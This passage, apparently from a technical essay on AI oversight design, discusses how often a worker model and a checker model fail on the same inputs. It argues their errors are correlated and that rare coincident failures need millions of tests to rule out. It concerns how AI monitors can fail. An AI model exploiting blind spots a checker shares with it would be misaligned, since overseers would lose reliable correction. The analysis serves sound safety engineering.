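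Designers can also measure how often the worker and checker fail together instead of assuming that their errors are independent. If the errors were independent, both copies would be wrong on two or three of 1,000 parts like those in the example, but the parts' actual difficulties would produce about 32 such failures. A modest test would reveal a difference that large if it used the system's real prompts and checking task. Rare coincident failures are as hard to rule out here as Butler and Finelli found them to be in conventional software. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million, a designer would have to test about three million parts without finding a coincident failure.
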